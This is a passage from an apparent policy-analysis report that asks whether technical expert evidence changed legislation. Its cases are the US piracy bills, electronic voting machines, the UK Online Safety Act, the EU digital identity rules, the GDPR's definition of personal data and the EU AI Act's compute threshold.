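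The legislative outcome matched the finding less closely here. The Falmouth participants agreed only about the K12 strain and the risk of epidemics. Their statement did not cover other microbes, or an infection that made a single laboratory worker ill. A bill exempting K12 experiments would have matched the finding closely, but dropping the legislation altogether went far beyond it.

Other explanations for the bills' failure are also strong. The bills would have regulated their critics' own laboratories. Scientists who drafted statements against the bills complained about costly bureaucracy and delays to research, and they could have made those complaints whatever the workshop had concluded. Curtiss himself had pointed out in 1976 that people might think researchers had a vested interest in the guidelines. On the other hand, some of the critics had raised the alarm in 1974, and a person who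 withdraws a warning is usually more persuasive than one who never gave it. The evidence probably helped to stop the bills, but nobody can say how much.

### The US online piracy bills, 2011 to 2012

Senator Patrick Leahy introduced the PROTECT IP Act on 12 May 2011 to cut Americans off from foreign websites that sold or shared pirated material. One of its measures would let a court order internet providers to filter domain name system (DNS) requests for an offending site's address. The DNS converts a readable web address into the numerical address that computers use.

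In the same month, five internet engineers and security researchers objected to this provision in *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements* (Crocker, Dagon and colleagues, 2011). They argued that filtering would be easy to evade and would conflict with DNSSEC, a security system then being introduced. DNSSEC attaches a digital signature to each DNS answer so that a computer can detect tampering. A provider that obeys a filtering order has to withhold or replace the true answer, as an attacker would.

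The engineers wanted a narrow change to the bill. They accepted its aim and thought its other remedies could achieve it, as CircleID (2011) reported on 25 May. They sent the paper to Senate leaders that month, but it had no visible effect. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill in May with the filtering provision in it, according to Krebs on Security's *DNS Filtering Bill Riles Tech Experts, Hacktivists* (2011).

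Over the summer the film industry and its allies disputed the analysis, and engineers answered them in the *Internet Engineers' Letter Urging Amendment of the PROTECT IP Act*. On 12 October one of the paper's five authors announced in CircleID (2011) that they had written to both the House and the Senate because they expected a similar House bill soon. On 26 October Representative Lamar Smith introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act, which also provided for orders requiring internet providers to block websites. The five had warned the House before the bill existed, when theory suggests that a change should be easiest, but the drafters still included the blocking provision.

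In January 2012, Leahy said he would have his bill's filtering provision studied before it took effect, and Smith said he would remove the provision from his. The White House also opposed filtering because of the security risk. Within a week, on 18 January, Wikipedia, Reddit and many other websites blacked out their pages in protest, and Google put a black bar over its logo. Congressional leaders shelved both bills almost at once.

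The blackout can't have directly caused the sponsors' concession, because it came later. But smaller protests had begun on 16 November, and by early January websites were openly planning the blackout, so the sponsors had good reason to offer their critics something.

The sponsors' choice of concession is better evidence that the engineers had influence. Opponents had attacked the bills on many grounds, including free speech, and the sponsors could have narrowed the definition of an offending site or weakened the rules on payments and advertising. Instead, they gave up the filtering provisions, as the engineers had been asking since May. Most likely, the protests forced the sponsors to concede something, and the technical analysis determined what. The bills failed because of the protests, so the change in this case that best matched the engineers' request never became law.

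For eight months the engineers had a clear finding, a specific request and access to the right people, but they made no progress. Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict this, because their solution was ready but politicians had little reason to want it until the protests grew.

### Electronic voting machines, 2002 to 2004

Congress passed the Help America Vote Act in 2002, after the disputed 2000 presidential election exposed the faults of punch-card ballots. The act paid states to replace old equipment. It required voting systems to produce a paper record for audits, but it did not require that voters be able to check that record before casting their ballots. Many states and localities bought touchscreen machines that gave voters no paper record to check.

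The main security finding came after the act had passed. Four computer scientists examined the source code of a Diebold voting machine that held a significant share of the market. They issued their paper, *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004), as a technical report on 23 July 2003 and published it at a conference the following May. They found that an ordinary voter could cast any number of votes without the machine's software detecting it, and that the programmers had used encryption incorrectly. They recommended a record that voters could verify, such as a printed ballot. The Congressional Research Service, in *Election Reform and Electronic Voting Systems (DREs)*, described the code more cautiously, as "purportedly" from such a machine.

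The timing was bad for influencing Congress but good for influencing the states. Federal money was now available, many places had not yet bought their machines, and the act left most election decisions to state and local governments. Starting in 2004, several states, including Ohio and California, passed laws requiring a paper record that voters could check. Congress did not add this requirement to the federal act.

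The finding that one product was badly insecure does not by itself justify those laws, because a state could instead have banned that product or tested machines more strictly. The case for requiring paper records for every machine also depends on the argument that testers will miss some flaws and that only a paper record lets officials recover the true count afterwards. Other experts disagreed with the remedy. Selker and Goler (2004), in *Security Vulnerabilities and Problems with VVPT*, described weaknesses in the paper trail itself.

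In March 2004, the Ohio election-law blog Equal Vote (2004) accepted that touchscreen security was a real concern but doubted that a paper copy would solve it. Its author thought the press was ignoring the groups of voters who would benefit from touchscreens, and disclosed that he was on a legal team trying to end Ohio's use of punch cards. The think tank ITIF later argued more broadly against compulsory paper trails, saying that weaknesses in particular machines did not justify condemning electronic voting as a whole.

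By the four tests, the study came before the state laws and matches them reasonably well, because it recommended the remedy that the states adopted. The route from the study to those laws is hard to establish. The Congressional Research Service summarised the study for Congress, where the law did not change. Showing that the study influenced any state's law, including Ohio's, would take testimony or drafting files from that state. There are also rival explanations. The Congressional Research Service described the dispute as a "long-simmering controversy" to which the study drew public attention, reports of machines malfunctioning were common, and states copy one another's laws. The study clearly helped to put the issue on state agendas, but it has not been shown to have shaped the wording of any statute.

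If an equally good study had appeared in the summer of 2002, Congress might have set one rule for the whole country before it paid for the machines. In 2003, the computer scientists had to rely on dozens of legislatures, some of which had already spent the money. The delay was less than a year, but this is a small example of Collingridge's dilemma.

### The UK Online Safety Act, 2023

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, not the company that carries it. Clause 122 of the UK's Online Safety Bill gave the communications regulator, Ofcom, the power to make messaging services scan for images of child sexual abuse. Cryptographers argued that any scanning of encrypted messages would undermine their privacy, because the software would have to either read each message before encrypting it or weaken the encryption. In July 2023, with the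 bill in its last stages in the House of Lords, dozens of British security researchers made this case in an open letter.

Baroness Fox raised their argument in the debate, asking the minister, Lord Parkinson, to explain in writing why the experts were wrong on the science, according to Open Rights Group's *Disappointment as peers fail to protect privacy on encrypted chats*. Other peers supported amendments to make Ofcom more accountable for its use of the power. In the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill Debate* (2023), one speaker on 19 July called the amendments "sub-optimal" but wanted them if the government would not rule out access to encrypted messages.

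The government made one change to the text, which would require Ofcom to commission a report from a "skilled person" before ordering a company to scan messages. Campaigners told Computer Weekly that this did not go far enough, since it added a step but left Ofcom's power to order scanning in place (*Government boosts protection for encryption in Online Safety Bill*).

The better-known concession was only a statement. *Online Safety Bill* (Parkinson, 2023), a letter to peers dated 4 September, listed the government's amendments for the bill's third reading two days later. At that reading, Parkinson told the Lords that Ofcom could not require a scanning technology if no suitable one existed. Many people took this as a retreat, and UKTN's *UK makes Online Safety Bill concession in encryption row* (2023) reported that ministers had conceded the technical point.

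But Parkinson had said nearly the same thing in the earlier debate. When Baroness Fox challenged him, he gave what Open Rights Group called the government's standard answer, that Ofcom would use the power on an encrypted service only when this was "technically feasible". The September statement attracted far more attention and was perhaps clearer, but it does not seem to contain a new policy. It also did not amend the act. British courts sometimes consult a minister's words to interpret an ambiguous law, but not to override clear text.

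Parkinson also defended Ofcom's power to require a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find a scanning technology, a power described in DLA Piper's *Online Safety Bill passed by the House of Lords*. The cryptographers had shown that no safe method existed in 2023, but a government can accept this and still want the power for when someone invents one. To defeat that argument, the cryptographers would have had to persuade ministers that a safe method was impossible in principle.

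Pressure from the messaging companies, rather than the technical evidence, could plausibly explain whatever did change. WhatsApp and Signal had threatened to leave the UK if the law forced them to weaken their encryption, and the September statement followed a round of last-minute meetings, according to Open Rights Group. The companies and the cryptographers made the same technical argument, but only the companies could withdraw a service that millions of voters used.

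The requirement for a skilled person's report broadly fits the expert criticism, because it brings technical advice into each decision. However, no distinctive detail links it to the researchers' letter, and peers were already pressing for more oversight. There is only weak evidence that the criticism influenced this requirement, and even weaker evidence that it influenced the statement.

### The EU digital identity regulation, 2023

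When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate that identifies it and contains a public key, which the browser uses to set up an encrypted connection. An organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the certificate, and each browser keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. If a trusted authority issues a false certificate, whoever holds the matching private key can impersonate the site and read what visitors send to it. Browser makers have removed authorities from their lists after such abuses, some of which involved governments.

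In June 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise "qualified" certificates from providers that national governments had approved. Security experts objected early, and in April 2022 individual members of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the technical development of the internet, signed a letter about the proposal, according to the IAB (2023). Under Article 45 of the position that Parliament adopted in March 2023, browsers could take necessary and proportionate measures against substantiated risks to security or privacy, provided they gave reasons and notified the authorities.

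The trilogue negotiators replaced that wording with something weaker. The draft agreement, in the Council of the European Union's four-column document dated 17 July 2023, forbade browsers to take any measure contrary to their duty to recognise the certificates. It allowed precautions only as an exception, for breaches of security or loss of integrity, and no longer for privacy. A national authority could ask the browser to end them. The draft also barred any mandatory requirements for the certificates beyond those in the regulation.

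Little time remained for objections. The negotiators settled all the outstanding articles at a technical meeting on 11 October, according to La Moncloa's *European Digital Identity Regulation (eIDAS2)* (2023). That month, in epicenter.works' *eIDAS Article 45 Recommendations*, expert groups asked for the earlier safeguard to be restored. On 2 November campaigners publicised an open letter from more than 500 security experts and researchers. The signatories wanted the text to make clear that Article 45 would not interfere with browsers' decisions about which keys and certificates to trust, a request reproduced in Last Chance for eIDAS's *Last Chance to fix eIDAS* (2023). The final trilogue took place on 8 November.

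The July draft and the agreed text, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2023), show what changed:

| Provision | 17 July 2023 | 10 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers must recognise the certificates (Article 45) | Yes | Same in substance |
| No further mandatory requirements (Article 45) | Yes | Same |
| National authority can ask a browser to end precautions (Article 45a-1) | Yes | Same |
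| Purpose of recognition (Recital 32) | To confirm who owns a site | "For the sole purpose" of confirming this |
| Browsers stay free to choose how they secure and encrypt web traffic (Recital 32) | Absent | Added |

The negotiators therefore changed an explanatory recital and left the binding articles unchanged. The scientists welcomed the new sentence but thought it contradicted the articles, and they cited an EU court judgment to show that a recital has limited force in such a conflict. They also rejected the idea that a browser could recognise a certificate only to show who owned a site, because under the current standard for secure connections, the certificate that establishes identity also helps set up the encryption.

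When Parliament approved the law on 29 February 2024, their criticism also led the Commission to attach a statement that Article 45 does not restrict browsers' own security policies or the way they authenticate encryption keys. The statement appears in the European Parliament's *European Digital Identity Framework* (2024). In 2025, the European Union repeated the recital's new wording in a recital to the rules for carrying out the regulation.

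The timing is consistent with the open letter having influenced the text, but the exact date of the change is unknown. The new sentence entered the text between 17 July and 10 November, and the letter dates from the last nine days of that period. Campaigners at Last Chance for eIDAS understood the change to Recital 32 to be last-minute, which suggests that the letter prompted it. If negotiators wrote the sentence in October, any influence would have come from the earlier objections. The sentence is close to what the signatories had asked for, though they had wanted binding protection. The letter could have reached negotiators through the Commission, which told journalists on 9 November that it had discussed the letter with its own experts. The Commission dismissed the worries as a "misunderstanding", and if it believed that, it had an obvious reason to add a clarifying sentence and leave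 the articles unchanged.

Pressure from browser makers is the main rival explanation. Google objected publicly on 3 November in *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) and urged lawmakers to listen to the scientists, and Mozilla ran its own campaign. Both had an interest in keeping control of their lists. The European Signature Dialog (2023), an industry group whose members sell these certificates, defended the trilogue text on 6 November. The experts and the browser makers wanted much the same thing, so the record doesn't show how much each influenced the text. It is reasonable to conclude that the technical criticism produced the new sentence in the recital, whichever group had more influence.

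The experts may have had more influence in the earlier round. Parliament put its March 2023 safeguard in an article, where it would have been binding, 11 months after the April 2022 letter. Nothing here documents how the safeguard got there. If the letter prompted it, the experts won a strong clause in the open stage and then lost much of it in the closed stage.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | When the evidence arrived | Came first | Text matches | Route documented | Rivals weaker | What changed |
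|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Bills pending | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Bills weakened, then died |
| Online piracy | In committee, and before the House bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Sponsors gave up filtering; bills died |
| Voting machines | After the federal law, before state laws | Yes, for the states | Partly | No | Unclear | States required paper records |
| Online Safety Act | Last stages in the Lords | Unclear | Partly | Yes | No | Extra report before a scanning order |
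| Digital identity | Last days of the trilogue | Probably | Yes, in a recital | Yes | Partly | Two additions to a recital |

No case cleanly passes all four tests, but the changes were smaller when the evidence arrived later. In the two cases where it arrived while bills were in committee, the bills failed. In the two where it arrived at the end, legislators added a procedural step and an explanatory sentence. This pattern fits the theories, but both failed bills were American, both late changes were European, and most bills in Congress fail anyway. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of the stage from that of the political system.

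It also matters whether experts are opposing a rule or asking for one. In four of the cases, experts opposed a rule or a power that the government wanted. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of the status quo have an advantage, and these experts also had companies, websites or their own profession on their side. AI safety researchers more often ask for a new duty that companies would rather avoid. The voting-machine case is the closest to their position. The researchers in that case got a new duty, but from state legislatures rather than Congress, and the link between their study and the wording of those laws is the least documented of the five.

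These cases are also well known, so they are not a random sample. Journalists and historians are more likely to write about a warning if something happened afterwards. Suppose that experts issue 100 technical warnings about bills and that 10 of them change the text. If half of the successful warnings become well known but only one in 20 of the others does, the well-known cases will include about five successes and four or five failures. Anyone who studied only those cases would estimate a success rate of roughly 50 percent instead of 10 percent. Public letters and protests are also more likely to become well known than an engineer's quiet call to a committee aide, so the sample probably leaves out some of the most effective contacts as well as most of the failures.

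## The General Data Protection Regulation, 2012 to 2016

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what companies and public bodies may do with information about people in the EU. Its history is unusually easy to check because one early draft leaked, the EU institutions published the later ones, and campaigners obtained many of the papers that lobbyists had sent to members of the European Parliament.

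### From leaked draft to law

The Commission's internal draft leaked in December 2011, and the formal proposal followed on 25 January 2012. According to Hildén's *The Politics of Datafication* (2019), business groups had dominated the consultations beforehand, but the proposal was closer to what civil society groups wanted. The number of submissions from each side was therefore a poor predictor of the proposal's content.

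Parliament's rapporteur was Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green on the civil liberties committee. He finished his draft report in December 2012, and members of various committees then tabled nearly 4,000 amendments. The civil liberties committee approved a compromise in October 2013 with one vote against, and the full Parliament backed it in March 2014 with 621 votes in favour. The governments did not agree their general approach until June 2015. The trilogue lasted from that month to December. The institutions adopted the law in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018.

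This section traces two provisions through the drafts, one on orders from foreign courts and authorities to hand over personal data held in Europe and the other on pseudonymous data, in which codes replace names.

| Date | Version | Clause on foreign authorities | Pseudonymous data |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Leaked draft | Present | Not defined |
| January 2012 | Commission proposal | Absent | Not defined |
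| December 2012 | Rapporteur's draft | Restored | Defined, and fully covered by the law |
| October 2013 | Committee compromise | Present | Defined as a kind of personal data |
| June 2015 | Council position | Absent | "Pseudonymisation" defined as a way of processing data |
| April 2016 | Final law | Present, but weaker | As in the Council position |

### LobbyPlag and the copied amendments

In early 2013 the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems compared amendments from Parliament's internal market committee with companies' position papers and noticed "striking similarities", as Agence Europe's *Industry scores data protection points at EP* reported. The website LobbyPlag went online on 11 February and let anyone make the same comparison. With help from the public, it matched members' amendments with passages from lobby papers and identified those with identical wording. The Daily Dot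 reported 64 such matches.

The copied papers came from Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation, according to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*. *Data Protection Regulation*, a briefing by the campaign group Open Rights Group, adds the trade association DigitalEurope and gives figures for three British members. LobbyPlag found lobbyists' text in 25.45 percent of Malcolm Harbour's amendments, 23.64 percent of Sajjad Karim's and 22.73 percent of Giles Chichester's. These percentages probably rest on small counts. Harbour's figure would fit 14 amendments out of 55, in which case one more match would have raised it by nearly two points. The figures also cover only three members, chosen by a campaign group, so they don't indicate how much Parliament as a whole copied.

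Verbatim copying comes close to satisfying three of the four tests of influence. The lobby paper came first, the wording matches, and the text must have reached the member's office. But copying does not show whether the member would have proposed the same change anyway. A member who already wanted lower fines might copy a paragraph to save time on drafting, the kind of help Hall and Deardorff describe. Marco Maas, who set up LobbyPlag, told The Independent about a German member who did not know where the wording of his amendment came from. In such a case, it seems unlikely that the member already wanted the change. Harbour replied that he had consulted extensively, and critics said that members on the privacy side had copied too.

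The percentages also count amendments that members tabled rather than those that Parliament adopted. When LobbyPlag launched, the civil liberties committee, which led Parliament's work on the regulation, had not yet published its amendments, and the internal market committee could only advise it. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, warned that finding a lot of lobbying was a starting point for analysis and "a very long way from the end-game".

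Word-for-word matching can also miss influence, since a lobbyist's idea may enter the law in different words. Hildén (2021), in *Lobby In/Policy Out?*, compared each institution's version of the regulation with the position papers and found that interest groups were the first to introduce key concepts in the GDPR. This comparison is better evidence about the law than LobbyPlag's counts because it traces ideas into the final text. Still, being first doesn't prove influence, since officials may already have had an idea before a group wrote it down.

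### What the Snowden disclosures changed

In late May 2013 Albrecht feared that Parliament was about to weaken existing law. He said that more than 80 percent of the amendments outsiders proposed to members came from companies. On 6 June the justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, said she would accept no less protection than the EU's 1995 data protection directive provided, which suggests that her side was on the defensive. A day later, newspapers published the first documents from Edward Snowden about the PRISM programme, through which the US National Security Agency collected data from American internet companies.

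Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, argues that Snowden's disclosures reversed Parliament's direction. He starts from Pepper Culpepper's theory of "quiet politics", which holds that business has the most power over issues the public ignores. On those issues, politicians rely on companies for expertise and expect no punishment from voters. When many people are paying attention to an issue, politicians look for other advice and siding with business becomes riskier.

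Rossi measured salience by counting newspaper articles on internet privacy in the five largest EU countries between January 2012 and March 2014. Coverage tripled after the disclosures. American companies, which had led the lobbying, now looked like partners in surveillance. Axel Voss and other members of the centre-right European People's Party, which had been turning against the regulation, called for an "anti-NSA" clause. Albrecht later said that the committee had agreed to his amendments strengthening privacy in only two hours, which was "a surprise for everybody".

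The centre-right's shift is the most persuasive part of this account, because those members had no other obvious reason to change sides that summer. But some of the contrast between early and late 2013 may come from comparing different committees. The opinions that favoured business came from advisory committees early in the year, while the October vote was in the civil liberties committee, whose rapporteur had proposed strict rules six months before the Snowden disclosures. Moulonguet's study of the same vote tests the roles of the lead committee, the rapporteur and the secretariat's officials as alternative explanations to outside events and lobbying.

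Hildén agrees that the disclosures changed Parliament but finds that they had little effect on the Council, which mostly sided with business. He also finds that the final regulation resembled the Council's position more than Parliament's. The governments' closed meetings may have shielded them from public anger, or the anger may have faded by the time they settled their position, two years after the first disclosures. Germany, at least, did react. Rossi reports that it had been among the fiercest opponents of the regulation in the Council, but that Chancellor Angela Merkel later criticised Britain for delaying it.

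The leaked draft of 2011 contained an article requiring a company to get a data protection authority's permission before complying with a foreign court's order for personal data. The Commission removed this article before publishing its proposal and left only a recital on the subject. Press reports later attributed the removal to American lobbying. Albrecht restored the article in his draft report of December 2012, before Snowden's disclosures, so they cannot explain its wording, but they probably won it votes. Parliament adopted the article, and a version survived the trilogue as Article 48 even though the Council's position had contained nothing like it. In the final version, a foreign order is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, but the company no longer needs an authority's permission and can still rely on the law's other grounds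 for transferring data.

Snowden's documents were evidence in that they revealed technical capabilities, but their effect on Parliament seems much more like that of a scandal. Scandals are one of the usual rival explanations when researchers claim credit for a change. As with the engineers who opposed the US piracy bills, people who had already drafted a clause were able to use the sudden attention.

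### Re-identification research and the definition of personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a company that can call its data anonymous does not have to follow the law when using it. Computer scientists had good reason to doubt such claims. Suppose a hospital removes the names from 100,000 patient records but leaves each patient's date of birth, sex and postcode district. With 80 years of birth dates, two sexes and 50 districts, 2.92 million combinations are possible (80 × 365 × 2 × 50). If every combination were equally likely, about 97 percent of patients would have one that nobody else in the data shared. Anyone who knew such a patient's birth date, sex and address could find their record. If the hospital gave ages instead of birth dates, each combination would cover about 12 patients, but a rare illness could still single out one of them.

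Real datasets had failed in much the same way. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov studied film ratings that Netflix had released without subscribers' names. They showed that eight ratings with approximate dates would single out 99 percent of the records, even if two ratings were wrong.

This research supports a broad definition of personal data, covering records without names if someone could realistically work out whom they describe. It also supports a test of identifiability that takes account of technology, because data that is anonymous today may become identifiable after somebody publishes a second dataset. The final regulation has both features. A recital lists "singling out" as a way of identifying people, and includes cost, time and technological developments among the factors to consider.

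The match is less impressive because drafters could have written much of the new definition from older European texts, without reading any computer science. The 1995 directive already covered people who could be identified indirectly, and under one of its recitals, officials were to consider the means that any other person might reasonably use to identify someone. In 2007, a year before the Netflix study, Europe's data protection authorities wrote about using identifiers to single someone out.

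The drafting history of pseudonymous data leaves a similar doubt. The term entered the text with Albrecht's draft, which applied the full force of the law to such data, according to Fieldfisher's *Pseudonymisation the benefits and getting regulation right*. Under one of his amendments, researchers using health data without consent would have to anonymise it or, if that was impossible, pseudonymise it to the highest technical standards and take all necessary measures to prevent re-identification. The amendment's written justification, reproduced in W3C's *Use of pseudonyms in Albrecht's Draft Report*, cites a 1997 Council of Europe recommendation on medical data, although the amendment sounds as if its author had read the research.

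The main dispute in 2013 was whether companies should face lighter rules for pseudonymous data. SCL's *Data Protection Reform* (2013) reproduces a statement of 28 February in which the data protection authorities addressed personal data and pseudonymisation. In April, Reding warned that pseudonymous data "must not become a Trojan horse", according to IAPP's *Reding pseudonymous data still personal data* (2013). Out-Law's *Kroes backs plans to enable pseudonymised data to be processed without consent* reported that Neelie Kroes, the commissioner for digital policy, instead wanted companies to be able to process such data without consent where they had a "legitimate interest".

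Neither side won completely. Stalla-Bourdillon and Knight (2016) explain in *Anonymous data v Personal data* that pseudonymised data stayed within the definition of personal data and did not become a special category with its own lighter rules. The law treats pseudonymisation as a safeguard that can help a company meet its duties. Stalla-Bourdillon and Knight also criticise the common assumption that anonymised data stays outside the law for good. They think the assessment of whether data is anonymous has to continue after release, because it depends on who holds the data and what other information they have.

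In February 2013, more than 100 European scholars in law, computer science and economics published a joint position, *Data Protection in Europe*, defending the reform against the lobbying. It came two months after Albrecht's draft, so it can't be the source of his definition. It may have helped him keep pseudonymous data covered by the law in October, but nobody seems to have shown that it changed any wording, and the regulators and Reding were already asking for the same result.

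Other academics wanted fewer restrictions on research. Science Europe's *Position Statement On the Proposed European General Data Protection Regulation* (2013) stressed how heavily research depends on datasets that include personal data. In April 2014, after Parliament had voted for strict limits on health research, a group of research bodies responded with the *Position of non-commercial research organisations and academics on the Data Protection Regulation* (2014). They conceded that a patient's age, postcode and illness could together identify the patient, but said some studies were impossible without those details. They wanted an exception for research with ethical approval and confidentiality safeguards, and the final law does let EU or national legislation permit research on health data without consent. Academics therefore disagreed about what the law should say, though both positions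 were consistent with the finding that re-identification is easy.

On the four tests, re-identification research came before the regulation, and its general conclusion fits the text. The text contains no detail that could only have come from a study, such as a numerical limit on the chance of identifying someone. The most likely route was through the data protection authorities, who followed the research, but no public document links a particular result to a particular clause. The rival explanation, that Parliament and the Council mostly kept the definition they already had, is at least as strong. The research probably made that definition easier to defend against companies seeking exemptions. This would count as influence if the exemptions would otherwise have passed, but it is impossible to tell from the drafts alone whether they would have.

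### The digital omnibus and a second dispute over the definition

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a package that also covers AI rules. Under the proposed definition of personal data, information would not necessarily be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if another organisation could. The Commission based this on a recent judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. According to Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026), the court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to re-identify people.

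If the hospital in the earlier example sent its coded records to an AI company and kept the key, the company might then be exempt from the GDPR for that data. The case for that exemption would depend on whether the company could identify patients without the key, which re-identification researchers know how to test. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) objected in *Déjà vu in data protection law* that some readings of the proposal largely disregard the current state of the art. Ted, a privacy researcher, explained in *On “simplifying” GDPR's definition of personal data* that an organisation that gets its data classed as not personal has no duties under the GDPR.

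The Council removed the new definition early. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported that a draft of 20 February 2026 left it out, and the governments confirmed this when they agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole. The same position would let companies with a legitimate interest train AI on personal data without pseudonymising it, though people could object.

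The Council's presidency explained its reasoning in an April working paper, reproduced in Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). It said that most governments opposed the new definition, and that it had considered the court's judgment and a joint opinion. The opinion came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The presidency mentioned no study of re-identification in explaining this change. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warning that the proposal would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". That is mainly a legal argument, though technical knowledge may lie behind it.

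The Council may also have had a procedural reason for deleting the definition. BusinessEurope (2026), the employers' federation, complained in May that the Council had justified the deletion by the lack of an impact assessment, while keeping other changes that lacked one too. If the federation is right, governments could have rejected the definition without forming a view on how easily people can be re-identified.

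Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the trilogue cannot start before then. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules. In October 2026 noyb, the campaign group that Schrems now chairs, graded them in *Ranking* (2026) by whether they would strengthen or weaken privacy. Readers could verify LobbyPlag's matches by comparing two texts, but noyb's grades depend on its own judgement of each amendment and do not show where the wording came from.

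Technical evidence may have a better chance of influencing how the law is applied after it passes. The presidency proposed replacing the new definition with an Article 29a, which would require the European Data Protection Board to issue an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation. The board would have to specify criteria for deciding whether pseudonymisation prevents outsiders from identifying people. Measurements of how often outsiders succeed, with which extra data and at what cost, would be directly relevant. The opinion would not bind companies or national authorities, but according to the Council of the EU paper it could eventually lead to a binding decision by the board in a particular case.

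## The EU AI Act, from proposal to final agreement

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no category for general-purpose AI models. The law that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024 has six articles on these models and requires companies to test the most capable ones and report serious incidents. Enough drafts are public to date most of these additions, but it is much harder to find out who asked for them.

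### How the rules took shape

The Commission's proposal regulated AI according to its use. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have strict duties, and the maker of a spam filter would not, even if both products ran on the same model.

In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) describes the first attempts to deal with general-purpose AI models. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and helped to shape the rules, so he isn't a neutral observer. In a public consultation in August 2021, the institute and other groups warned that the proposal didn't address models that cut across its high-risk categories. That November, Slovenia, which held the Council presidency, suggested that general-purpose AI might need to be treated separately. France, which held the presidency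 next, proposed a separate set of rules in 2022.

EU governments agreed their general approach on 6 December 2022. Its Article 4b covered general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ones and let the Commission adjust the requirements later. Article 28b of Parliament's June 2023 position went further by applying to foundation models before anyone had built them into a product and by setting out the duties in the law itself. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note to the national ambassadors, compares the two positions and concludes that similar concerns lay behind both.

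In October 2023 Spain, which held the Council presidency during the trilogue, proposed three tiers of rules. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), all foundation models would have some transparency duties and "very capable" ones would have more. The third tier would cover general-purpose systems used at scale.

France, Germany and Italy then rejected the plan. They asked in a joint paper for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of "untested norms" (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act update*, 2023). Negotiators made no progress on foundation models at a technical meeting on 27 November (Agence Europe, *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*). The presidency sent the ambassadors a compromise text the next day. A revised version, the *Compromise proposal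 on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), followed on 6 December, and the negotiators provisionally agreed on these rules within a day or so.

EU negotiators agreed on the whole Act on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*).

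| Draft | What it covers | Main duties | Threshold for the strictest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Uses of AI | None specific to general-purpose models | None |
| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that may form part of high-risk ones | Requirements for the Commission to adjust later | None |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Identify foreseeable risks; disclose more about generative models | None |
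| Presidency compromise, 28 November 2023 | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Evaluation and documentation for all; risk reduction, incident reports and security for systemic risk | 10^26 operations, or 10,000 business users |
| Revised compromise, 6 December 2023 | The same | Documentation for all; evaluation, adversarial testing and energy reporting added to the systemic-risk duties | 10^25 operations |

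The last two drafts differ a good deal, though they are only eight days apart. The earlier one required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The later one limited this requirement to developers of models with systemic risk, which should have pleased the three governments. But it also required these developers to carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and the lower threshold put more developers in the top tier.

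The three governments partly got the codes they wanted. A company can use a code of practice to show that it is meeting its duties, but the duties themselves are binding.

### Where the 10^25 threshold came from

Article 51 of the final law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the law defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the December draft, a company could argue that its model was an exception that posed no systemic risk despite passing the threshold.

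A common rule of thumb shows what the number means. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

The final law presumes that this model has high-impact capabilities. The November draft set the threshold at 10^26, so it would have presumed this only if the developer had trained the model on more than eight times as much data.

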